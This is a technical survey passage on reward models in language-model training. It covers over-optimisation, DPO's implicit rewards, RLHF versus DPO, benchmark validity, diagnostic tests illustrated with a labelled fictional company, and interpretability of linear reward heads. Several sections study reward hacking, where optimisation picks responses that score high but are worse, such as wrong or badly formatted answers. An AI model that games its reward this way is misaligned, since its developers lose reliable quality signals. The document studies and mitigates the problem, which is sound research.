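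Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, analyse a general version of this problem. Each response is represented by an embedding $y$ of $d$ numbers. The true reward is $\theta^*\cdot y$ and the learned reward is $\hat\theta\cdot y$. The true reward depends only on the component of $y$ in a subspace with far fewer than $d$ dimensions, and the two rewards agree for every embedding in that subspace. The learned weights can be anything outside it. The embeddings follow a normal distribution that can extend in every direction, including those where the learned weights are wrong.

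To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the responses vary equally in all directions. Let $s$ be the length of the true weight vector and $e$ the length of the stray part of the learned one. Picking the truly best of $n$ responses would gain about $s\sqrt{2\log n}$. Picking the highest-scoring one gains only a fraction of that:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+e^2/s^2}}$$

Best-of-n sampling gets 71% of the possible gain if the stray part is as long as the true part, and 32% if the stray part is three times as long. The optimal-policy formula gives the same fraction for a trained policy. Training moves the centre of the distribution from zero to $\hat\theta/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $(s^2+e^2)/2\beta^2$. When $e=s$, half of that divergence comes from changes that don't affect true quality.

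In this model, though, the error makes up the same share of a high score at every level, so the true reward rises less than it should but keeps rising as $n$ grows. For quality to decline, bad responses have to be more common among the highest scores than among ordinary ones. Suppose one response in a thousand is terrible but gets the top score. Best-of-4 sampling picks such a response 0.4% of the time, and best-of-512 does so 40% of the time.

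Something like this happened when Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question and used an open reward model, OASST, to choose between them. They also tested a penalty for unfamiliar responses. A small network learned to predict one of the reward model's hidden layers on ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions, and its prediction error on a new answer, times a constant, came off that answer's score. The percentages of correct answers were:

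| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty limited the damage on all three tests, including two on which the small network had not trained. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, so using this reward model at all made the results worse. It is weak by current standards, and a better one might not fail in the same way. Part of the penalty's benefit may also come from formatting, since familiar answers tend to have the right format. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was wrong and lacked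 the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

The penalty's benefit depended on using the reward model's own features. When the small network predicted the features of a randomly initialised network, accuracy on GSM8K at $n=512$ was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's features at the same penalty strength. A more accurate predictor was not better, because it could also reconstruct the features of unusual answers and so failed to flag them.

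*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as pushing the policy into the "null space" of the reward model, meaning whatever its scores cannot register. It reports the pattern in RLHF, in direct preference optimization and in selection at the time of answering. But the formula suggests that the policy keeps the reference model's proportions between responses the score doesn't distinguish, and that optimisation does its damage where the score responds to something people don't value.

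### Measured curves

*Over-optimisation* is the point in training or selection after which a higher score goes with lower true quality. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses several human ratings of the same items to predict how much a small amount of optimisation against a fixed score will improve human ratings. The optimal-policy formula suggests why this is feasible. As $1/\beta$ rises from zero, the true reward at first changes in proportion to its covariance with the score among the reference model's responses. Ordinary samples are enough to estimate this covariance, but they may not contain the rare responses that heavy optimisation depends on.

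In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model so that they could check true quality whenever they needed to. This model compared pairs of responses by Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 1,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each one for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt (a KL divergence of about 8), and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any $n$.

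That peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons $M$. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. A $\log M$ curve explained 99.0%, so the data for this model can't distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted better for the larger models. It also fitted well when the team applied the optimal-policy formula directly to the 8,192 sampled responses, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and slightly less closely when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

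The team derived this form from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. No policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference model and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 37% if $p=1$. The bound also suggests letting the policy drift until $K$ is about $\log(pM)$. A developer would struggle to apply that rule, since it gives 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons with $p=1$ and 5.7 with $p=0.001$, and nobody knows $p$ for real prompts.

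There is also a mismatch between the theory and the experiment. If rewards are independent, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but the experiment tested reward models on new responses to new prompts, where any gain had to come from generalisation. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain the good fit in the experiment. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

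They build on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), which also used a large reward model in place of people. The true gain from best-of-n sampling followed $d(a-bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model being optimized. The gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed $d(a-b\log d)$.

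Not every imperfect reward model produces this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

#### Updating the reward model during training

The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, adapt the reward model to the changing policy without retraining all of it. Their scoring head takes as input both the policy's last-layer hidden states and the reward model's own embedding. After each round of policy training, they update the head and the layer that combines the two inputs, and leave the backbone frozen.

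Updating the reward model on pairs it labels itself raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Each update trains it to prefer the response it scored highest for a prompt over the one it scored lowest, with no new human judgements. If it overrates padded answers, it will label them as winners, and training on those labels will reinforce the error. The method may help the reward model distinguish responses that have become very similar, but it can't add a preference that the original comparisons missed.

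### A policy as its own reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) turns the optimal-policy formula around. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be impossible to compute, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is a per-prompt offset, so it cancels in the score gap. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

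$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO therefore fits a reward model whose score for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability of writing it divided by the reference model's. In the example with responses A, B and C, these *implicit* scores are 0.135, 0.135 and −0.865. A and B are tied and C is exactly 1 lower, as in the original scores. DPO uses no separate reward head, and the trained policy is also the reward model.

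DPO still over-optimises. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that policies trained this way also degrade as they move far from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO is limited by its data, normally a fixed set of comparisons. A theorem they cite guarantees the best policy only if those comparisons cover what any policy might write, whereas reinforcement learning, which generates new text during training, needs coverage only of what the best policy would write.

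#### Why implicit scores generalise differently

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit scores with those of a reward model with its own head. Both fitted the training data about equally well. In five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit scores were less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy trained with DPO can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so the need to learn both does not explain DPO's difficulties. The policy can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while becoming at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to answer correctly. If $\delta=\beta$ and the reference model is right once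 in a billion tries, the policy needs to be right no more than about 2.7 times in a billion. The paper tests this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check and hard to find. Implicit scores picked out the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate head, though the policy never wrote a valid route itself.

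Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each kind of score depends on individual tokens. With a frozen backbone and a linear head, a training step changes a new response's score according to how similar its embedding is to those of the two compared responses. Embeddings largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains too. An implicit score instead depends on the probability of particular tokens. Suppose responses are single words and people prefer "Yes" to "No". A training step then changes only those two words' output weights. The scores of "Sure" and "Nope" stay equal, so the implicit reward model still cannot rank them.

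In longer responses, training can move a paraphrase's implicit score in the wrong direction. The team trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both were always right on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate head was still always right, but the implicit scores were right about 2% of the time.

That test used only four answers of each kind, so it exaggerates what happens with varied data. When six language models of one to eight billion parameters were trained on ordinary chat comparisons, with every weight updated, separate heads were usually more accurate than implicit scores on familiar data and on paraphrased or translated responses. When these models were tested on mathematics and code, implicit scores did as well or better. Judges that answer "Yes" or "No" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score behaved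 like separate heads, so the weakness comes from scoring a response by its own probability, not from using the language model's output layer.

### Limits of the reward model and limits of the policy

RLHF and DPO would give the same policy if the reward model could represent the true reward and the policy model could represent the optimal policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens when either can't, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

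| | The policy's design can express the best policy | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's design can express the true scores | Equal | RLHF is at least as good |
| It cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

When the policy is limited and the reward model isn't, RLHF learns the true scores and then finds the best available policy for them. DPO finds the policy whose implicit scores best predict people's choices, which may not be the available policy with the highest reward. When the reward model is limited and the policy isn't, RLHF optimizes for the wrong scores, while DPO reaches the best policy because it doesn't train a separate reward model. This second case probably applies to a linear head on a frozen backbone paired with a fully trained policy, and to a reward model much smaller than its policy, like InstructGPT's.

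If the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. Online DPO, which collects labels on pairs generated by the current policy, can then beat both because it fits the scores on the kinds of responses the policy produces. It cannot close the gap between DPO and RLHF when only the policy is limited.

A policy also has more to learn than a reward model of the same size. Suppose a response has two tokens and the reward is 1 if the second is good and 0 otherwise. The reference model starts with A or B equally often, and it writes a good second token 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. The reward model can ignore the first token. With $\beta=1$, the best policy must start with A 68% of the time, because A makes a good second token more likely. The policy therefore has to learn both what people like and how the reference model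 continues from each point.

This also affects how much data each method needs. If only a few features matter, the reward model's weights are mostly zero, and Yao and colleagues show that it can then learn from far fewer comparisons. The weights the policy must learn also depend on the reference model's behaviour and are generally not sparse. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task with $d$ features, of which $k$ are relevant. With $n$ comparisons, the error is proportional to $d/n$ for DPO and roughly $k\log d/n$ for a separate reward model. Achieving the smaller error requires searching over sets of features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. They also give a guarantee for a practical sparse method, but it is no better than DPO's error at the sample sizes where they prove that DPO's error must be proportional to $d/n$.

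Their results match the table. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and took an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing everything except the head and the last block. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, but worse when only the reward model was. It also did worse when both were limited, which the team attributes to a very weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model with its own head predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit scores as data became scarce. The language model is small and old, but these are among the few experiments that restrict the two models separately.

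### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy, because pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the score gaps and which responses the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the scores of the starting policy's responses vary little, both the score and the true reward rise slowly. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give the policy's usual responses scores between 1.00 and 1.01. Another might make some mistakes but spread the same responses between 0 and 3, and so train a better policy in the same time. Since the spread depends on which responses the policy writes, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues found that separate heads consistently gave larger gaps than implicit scores, relative to the overall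 spread of the scores, which may be a further advantage in reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) trained policies with PPO against reward models of different accuracy. Among the eight reward models it lists as strong and "on-policy", meaning well matched to the policy, accuracy on its benchmark ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%. The policies' average scores ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the least accurate of the eight reward models produced the highest-scoring policy. These score differences are too small to show that accuracy does harm, but 13 more points of accuracy brought no improvement here. Accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly among Raychev and colleagues' judges.

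A benchmark can also test reward models on comparisons that don't fit the task. The best evidence that accuracy matters when the test does fit comes from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which trained the same eight-billion-parameter policy using GRPO with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark for cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the policies did on related tasks, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%.

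*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for individual users' preferences, on weaker evidence. It compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with the quality of the policies trained using those models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-n results, while the other two had at most 0.14. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, in which case a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

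For judges that write out their reasoning, a stricter test than accuracy may better predict the quality of the policies trained with them. *R-Align* (2026) counts a verdict as correct only if the reasoning behind it is also sound. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality, while ordinary accuracy predicted policy quality only weakly. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring the longer answer, passes an accuracy test if the better answers in the test happen to be longer. During training, the same judge rewards a policy for writing longer answers even when they are no better.

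## Finding out what limits a reward model

When a reward model picks the wrong response in a third of held-out comparisons, the embedding may lack the relevant information, the head may be too simple to use it, or there may be too few comparisons to learn from. The annotators may also disagree so much that no model could do much better. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these causes, and each needs a different remedy. Seven tests help to tell them apart:

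| Test | Telling result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy with annotator agreement | Accuracy is near the limit that agreement implies | Disagreement |
| Replace the linear head with an MLP | Accuracy rises clearly | Weak head |
| Train the backbone | Accuracy rises well above the MLP's | Weak features |
| Train on a quarter, half and all of the data | Accuracy is still rising at the end | Too little data |
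| Refit with several seeds | The fits pick different winners | Too little data |
| Count cycles among triples of responses | There are more cycles than noise would produce | Disagreement that no single score can represent |
| Test on shifted prompts and responses | Accuracy falls but human agreement doesn't | Too little variety in the data, or features that work only on familiar text |

An invented example can show how the results fit together. A company trains a reward model for its customer-support chatbot. The model is a linear head on a frozen backbone that produces a 2,048-dimensional embedding. The company has 24,000 training comparisons and 3,000 test comparisons, each judged by one person. The model gets 66% of the test comparisons right.

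### How high accuracy could go

Developers often treat the rate at which two annotators agree as an upper limit on a reward model's accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does this for 5,651 pairs of research reports, each labelled by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time and the paper's model reached 65.68% accuracy, so the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

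That limit is too low. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B in every pair. A model that always picks A predicts a random person's choice 80% of the time, but two people agree only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time. In general, if the agreement rate is $a$, the best possible accuracy on labels from single annotators lies between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The lower value applies when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper when all pairs are equally disputed. An agreement rate of 71.4% allows an accuracy of up to 82.7%, so the research-report model may have had 17 points left to gain rather than six. Models can exceed the agreement rate, as one did on HH-RLHF. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives that dataset's agreement rate as about 63%, yet the model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the helpful half reached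 72.6% accuracy on helpfulness comparisons.

More votes per pair give a better estimate. The fictional company has five people judge 500 of its test pairs. They are unanimous on 200, split four to one on 250 and split three to two on 50, which makes the agreement rate 74%. Each person's choice matches the majority of the other four 83% of the time, counting ties as half, so the model is about 17 points below its limit. The model also gets only 73% of the unanimous pairs right, and disagreement among the judges can't explain those errors.

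The limit can differ greatly between qualities. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements per pair, Wang, He and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides in 45.6% of cases on overall preference but were fully consistent in 87.1% on harmlessness. *UrbanAlign* (2026) predicts how people compare street photographs. For each of six questions, it splits each pair's voters into two random groups and measures how often the groups' majorities agree. The groups agreed most often, 86.7% of the time, about which street looked more depressing. The model did worst on that question, at 68.5%, so disagreement among voters doesn't explain its errors there.

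Disagreement and model error can also occur together. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared human scores with those of INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, on 500 items. The correlation was 0.246, and fell to 0.200 without the 25 least disputed items. Disputed items were harder, but the correlation across all 500 was already low.

### Changing the head, the backbone and the amount of data

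The company next replaces its linear head with an MLP and leaves the backbone frozen. Test accuracy rises by less than a point, to 66.6%, which may be chance with 3,000 test pairs. On the training pairs, the linear head gets 69% right and the MLP 78%. The MLP can therefore express more, but what it has learned beyond the linear head barely improves its accuracy on new pairs. The head is not the main problem at this data size, though an MLP might do better with more comparisons.

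Wang, He and colleagues tested a far more flexible head on a frozen backbone. It starts from random noise and uses the embedding to refine it, in ten steps, into ratings for 19 qualities. The score averages 32 draws. Trained on the same data as ArmoRM, this *diffusion* head averaged 66.2% on five benchmarks, against ArmoRM's 62.3%. More than half of the lead came from one benchmark, and the diffusion head scored slightly lower than ArmoRM on RewardBench 2, with 65.6% against 66.5%. The backbone came from an existing reward model that averaged 64.3% with its original scalar head and different training data, so even a very flexible head seems to have added only about two points.

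When the company trains the backbone with adapters and keeps the linear head, accuracy rises to 73%. This points to weak features. To find out whether data is also short, the company repeats both fits on smaller random samples:

| Training comparisons | Frozen backbone (%) | Trained backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 64.6 | 68.6 |
| 12,000 | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| 24,000 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

The last doubling of the number of comparisons added half a point for the frozen model and 2.1 points for the trained one. More comparisons would have been nearly useless before the company trained the backbone, but now they are worth buying. Whether there is enough data depends on the model's design, so a developer has to redraw the curve after changing the design.

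Better data can greatly improve a reward model built on the same backbone. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors and distracting styles. Skywork's first-generation reward model on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.7%. Its second-generation model on the same backbone averaged 92.8%, and a version trained with 40 million pairs averaged 96.0%. The backbone could evidently support much higher scores than the first model achieved. Skywork also changed how it selected the data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of using more of it.

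### Seeds, cycles and shifted text

The company trains its improved model five times with different seeds. Each of the five models is right on about 73% of the test pairs, but any two disagree on 15% of them. Averaging the five scores raises accuracy to 74.5%. The extra 1.5 points come from cancelling chance differences between the models, which training on more comparisons should also reduce. With a linear head on a frozen backbone, disagreement between seeds may only mean that training stopped too early.

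To look for cycles, the company collects new judgements. Five people compare every pair among three responses to each of 100 prompts, making 1,500 judgements in all. The majorities form a cycle for four prompts. The company then fits one score per response and simulates votes from those scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulations average 3.6 cycles, so noise can explain the four, and there is no reason to switch to a pairwise model. Fifteen cycles would have been a reason to switch, but a small excess over the simulated average would not. Scores fitted to only five votes per pair exaggerate the gaps between responses, so the simulations produce too few cycles.

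*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the judgements in this way before training anything. Two groups of five professional designers ranked images from four generators on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The team compared three statistics with what random rankings would produce: how similar the designers' rankings were, how large the majorities were, and how often the majorities formed cycles. Together these help to distinguish random answers from a weak shared taste and from camps with incompatible tastes. Every criterion differed from random on at least two of the three statistics, but typography and spatial accuracy carried about twice as much signal as colour harmony. A small MLP head trained on the data reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with the 74.1% that the team estimates for a single designer.

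The last test is to change the input text. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model for English summaries by translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% with translated prompts, to 65.7% with translated summaries and to 64.4% with both. When the researchers garbled words at random instead, even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected, which suggests that the model largely judged each summary without using the prompt. A developer can easily check for this by giving each test pair a prompt from a different pair. If accuracy barely falls, the reward model is ignoring the prompt.

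LeVine and colleagues also compared accuracy with confidence, the probability the model assigns to its choice. On mildly garbled summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. On badly garbled ones, confidence dropped as well. Mild shifts may therefore be more dangerous, because they are harder to detect from the model's confidence.

The fictional company's model gets 71% right on prompts about new topics but only 64% on responses from the latest version of the chatbot. The company measures agreement again to check whether the newer responses are closer in quality and harder to tell apart. Agreement is 73%, almost the same as before, so the drop is due to the model.

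The original model was wrong on 34% of the test pairs. Disagreement accounts for about 17 of those points, and training the backbone removed seven. Too little data probably explains most of the remaining ten. The company should keep the scalar head, train the backbone, and spend its labelling budget on responses from the current chatbot. If the trend continues, doubling the data would raise accuracy on the original test to about 75%.

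### RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks, especially those that report each skill separately, can suggest where to look before a developer pays for new labels. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model has to score the one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

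| Model (scores in %) | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

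These figures date from 2025, but the top model was still the most accurate scalar model listed in *Skill-RM*'s June 2026 comparison. In the same comparison, two 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored 71.0% and 70.1%, and a 32-billion-parameter system with written rubrics scored 82.3%.

The benchmark's team also trained its own reward models with different backbones and data, which helps to separate two of the causes. The backbone mattered most in mathematics, where reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The data mattered more in other categories. Skywork's preference data helped with safety and focus, while Tulu's helped with factuality, and combining the two gave a better average than either alone for every backbone. Reward models are usually trained for one pass over the data, but a second pass sometimes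 helped, and eight of the team's 18 best models had two passes.

Most of these models score lowest on precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". Weak features are a plausible cause, since a backbone reads tokens and its embedding may not record which letters a response contains. Systems that check explicit criteria do better. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns written criteria from preferences and scored 81.9% in this category, against 64.1% for the leading Skywork model in the same test. On safety it scored only 72.4% against Skywork's 96.7%, a gap the paper attributes to Skywork's dedicated safety data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric and an overall grade with small programs that check constraints exactly, and this combination had the highest overall score among the systems the paper compared on RewardBench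 2.

Average scores on the benchmark predicted how well reward models worked in best-of-16 sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models. They were much less predictive of results in policy training. High-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when the two had been built on different models, even closely related ones. For example, one pairing used a reward model built on Llama Instruct and a policy built on Tulu 3, which also derives from Llama. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

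### RMGAP and differing preferences

Most benchmarks assume that one response is best for everybody. *RMGAP*, from May 2026, tests whether a reward model can change its ranking when the request changes. Each of its 1,097 items starts with one task and four responses whose styles differ clearly in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then writes a new prompt that makes that response the best choice. For the task of defining armed robbery, one prompt requests wording for a legal document and another requests an explanation for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 12 prompts per item.

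The benchmark reports three metrics: pairwise accuracy; the share of prompts for which the right response gets the top score; and *ranking consistency*, the share of cases in which the reward model ranks the four responses the same way for all three versions of a prompt.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Right response first (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (scalar) | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
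| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen3 235B, grading each response | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |

Consistency means little without accuracy. Each response is the right one for a quarter of the prompts, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent but would get only 50% of pairs and 25% of first places right. Two policies trained with DPO came fairly close to this, with implicit scores that were consistent 56% to 59% of the time but right on only about 55% of pairs.

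The large judge's 16% probably overstates its sensitivity to wording. The test shuffles the four responses before the judge ranks them, so a judge that favours certain positions looks inconsistent even if the paraphrase made no difference. The order doesn't affect a scalar model, so averaging the judge's rankings over several orders would make the comparison fairer.

Capacity doesn't seem to be the main limit here, since a model with 235 billion parameters did no better than one with eight billion. General skill doesn't carry over completely either. The Qwen-based Skywork model beat the Llama-based one on RMGAP, 70.0% to 68.0%, but trailed it by almost six points on RewardBench 2. *Personalized RewardBench* likewise found that larger models were not reliably better at predicting individual users' preferences, and its best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. These models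 may lack training comparisons in which the better style depends on the request, though nobody has tested that by adding such data. RMGAP's prompts and responses come from language models, so its scores may not apply exactly to real users.

### Reading a linear head

These tests can show that the features are at fault without showing which ones. A linear head makes it possible to look inside, because every layer of the backbone adds its output to a running total, and the head takes a weighted sum of that total at the last token. *reward-lens* uses this to divide the score exactly among the layers:

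$$r = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\bigl(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\bigr) + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector at the last token before the first layer, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP parts of layer $\ell$ add. The library folds a final rescaling step into $w$.

Applying $w$ to the running total after each layer shows where a preference forms. In Skywork's first-generation Llama 3.1 8B model, the gap between the preferred and the rejected response typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the position varied much more from pair to pair. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten components that contributed most to the gap in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

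A component with a large contribution may only pass on what earlier layers computed, so the contribution doesn't prove that the component causes the preference. *Activation patching* tests causes more directly by replacing one component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response and measuring how much the score changes. The two methods ranked the 64 components differently, and the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.6 points to Skywork's gap but had almost no patching effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30 points.

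The paper explains this by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for what the patch removes. That can't be right for the last MLP, because no later layer could compensate. A likelier explanation is how the library handles length. It patches only as many positions as the shorter text has, so if the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original value, and the head uses only that token. A patch to an early layer still affects the last token through attention. The correlations are also based on three pairs per model, so they are weak evidence about reward models in general.

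Another of the library's tests adds a direction that represents a concept, such as agreement with the user, to the running total and measures the change in score. In Skywork the score rose linearly for all six concepts tested, with a slope that was always about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and $w$. The head's arithmetic would produce this relationship, so the slopes add little information beyond the cosines.

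None of these readings shows which words changed the score, because the library analyses only the last token. To find out, a developer has to edit the text and score it again. The library includes a few pairs that differ only in length, confidence, formatting, flattery or repetition. Skywork's model gave lower scores to the confident and heavily formatted versions and ArmoRM gave them higher ones, but each result comes from only two pairs. The paper recommends that developers use at least 30 pairs of their own for each quality. If the fictional company suspects that its model fails on the latest chatbot's responses because they contain more bullet points, it can score 30 of those responses with and without the bullets.
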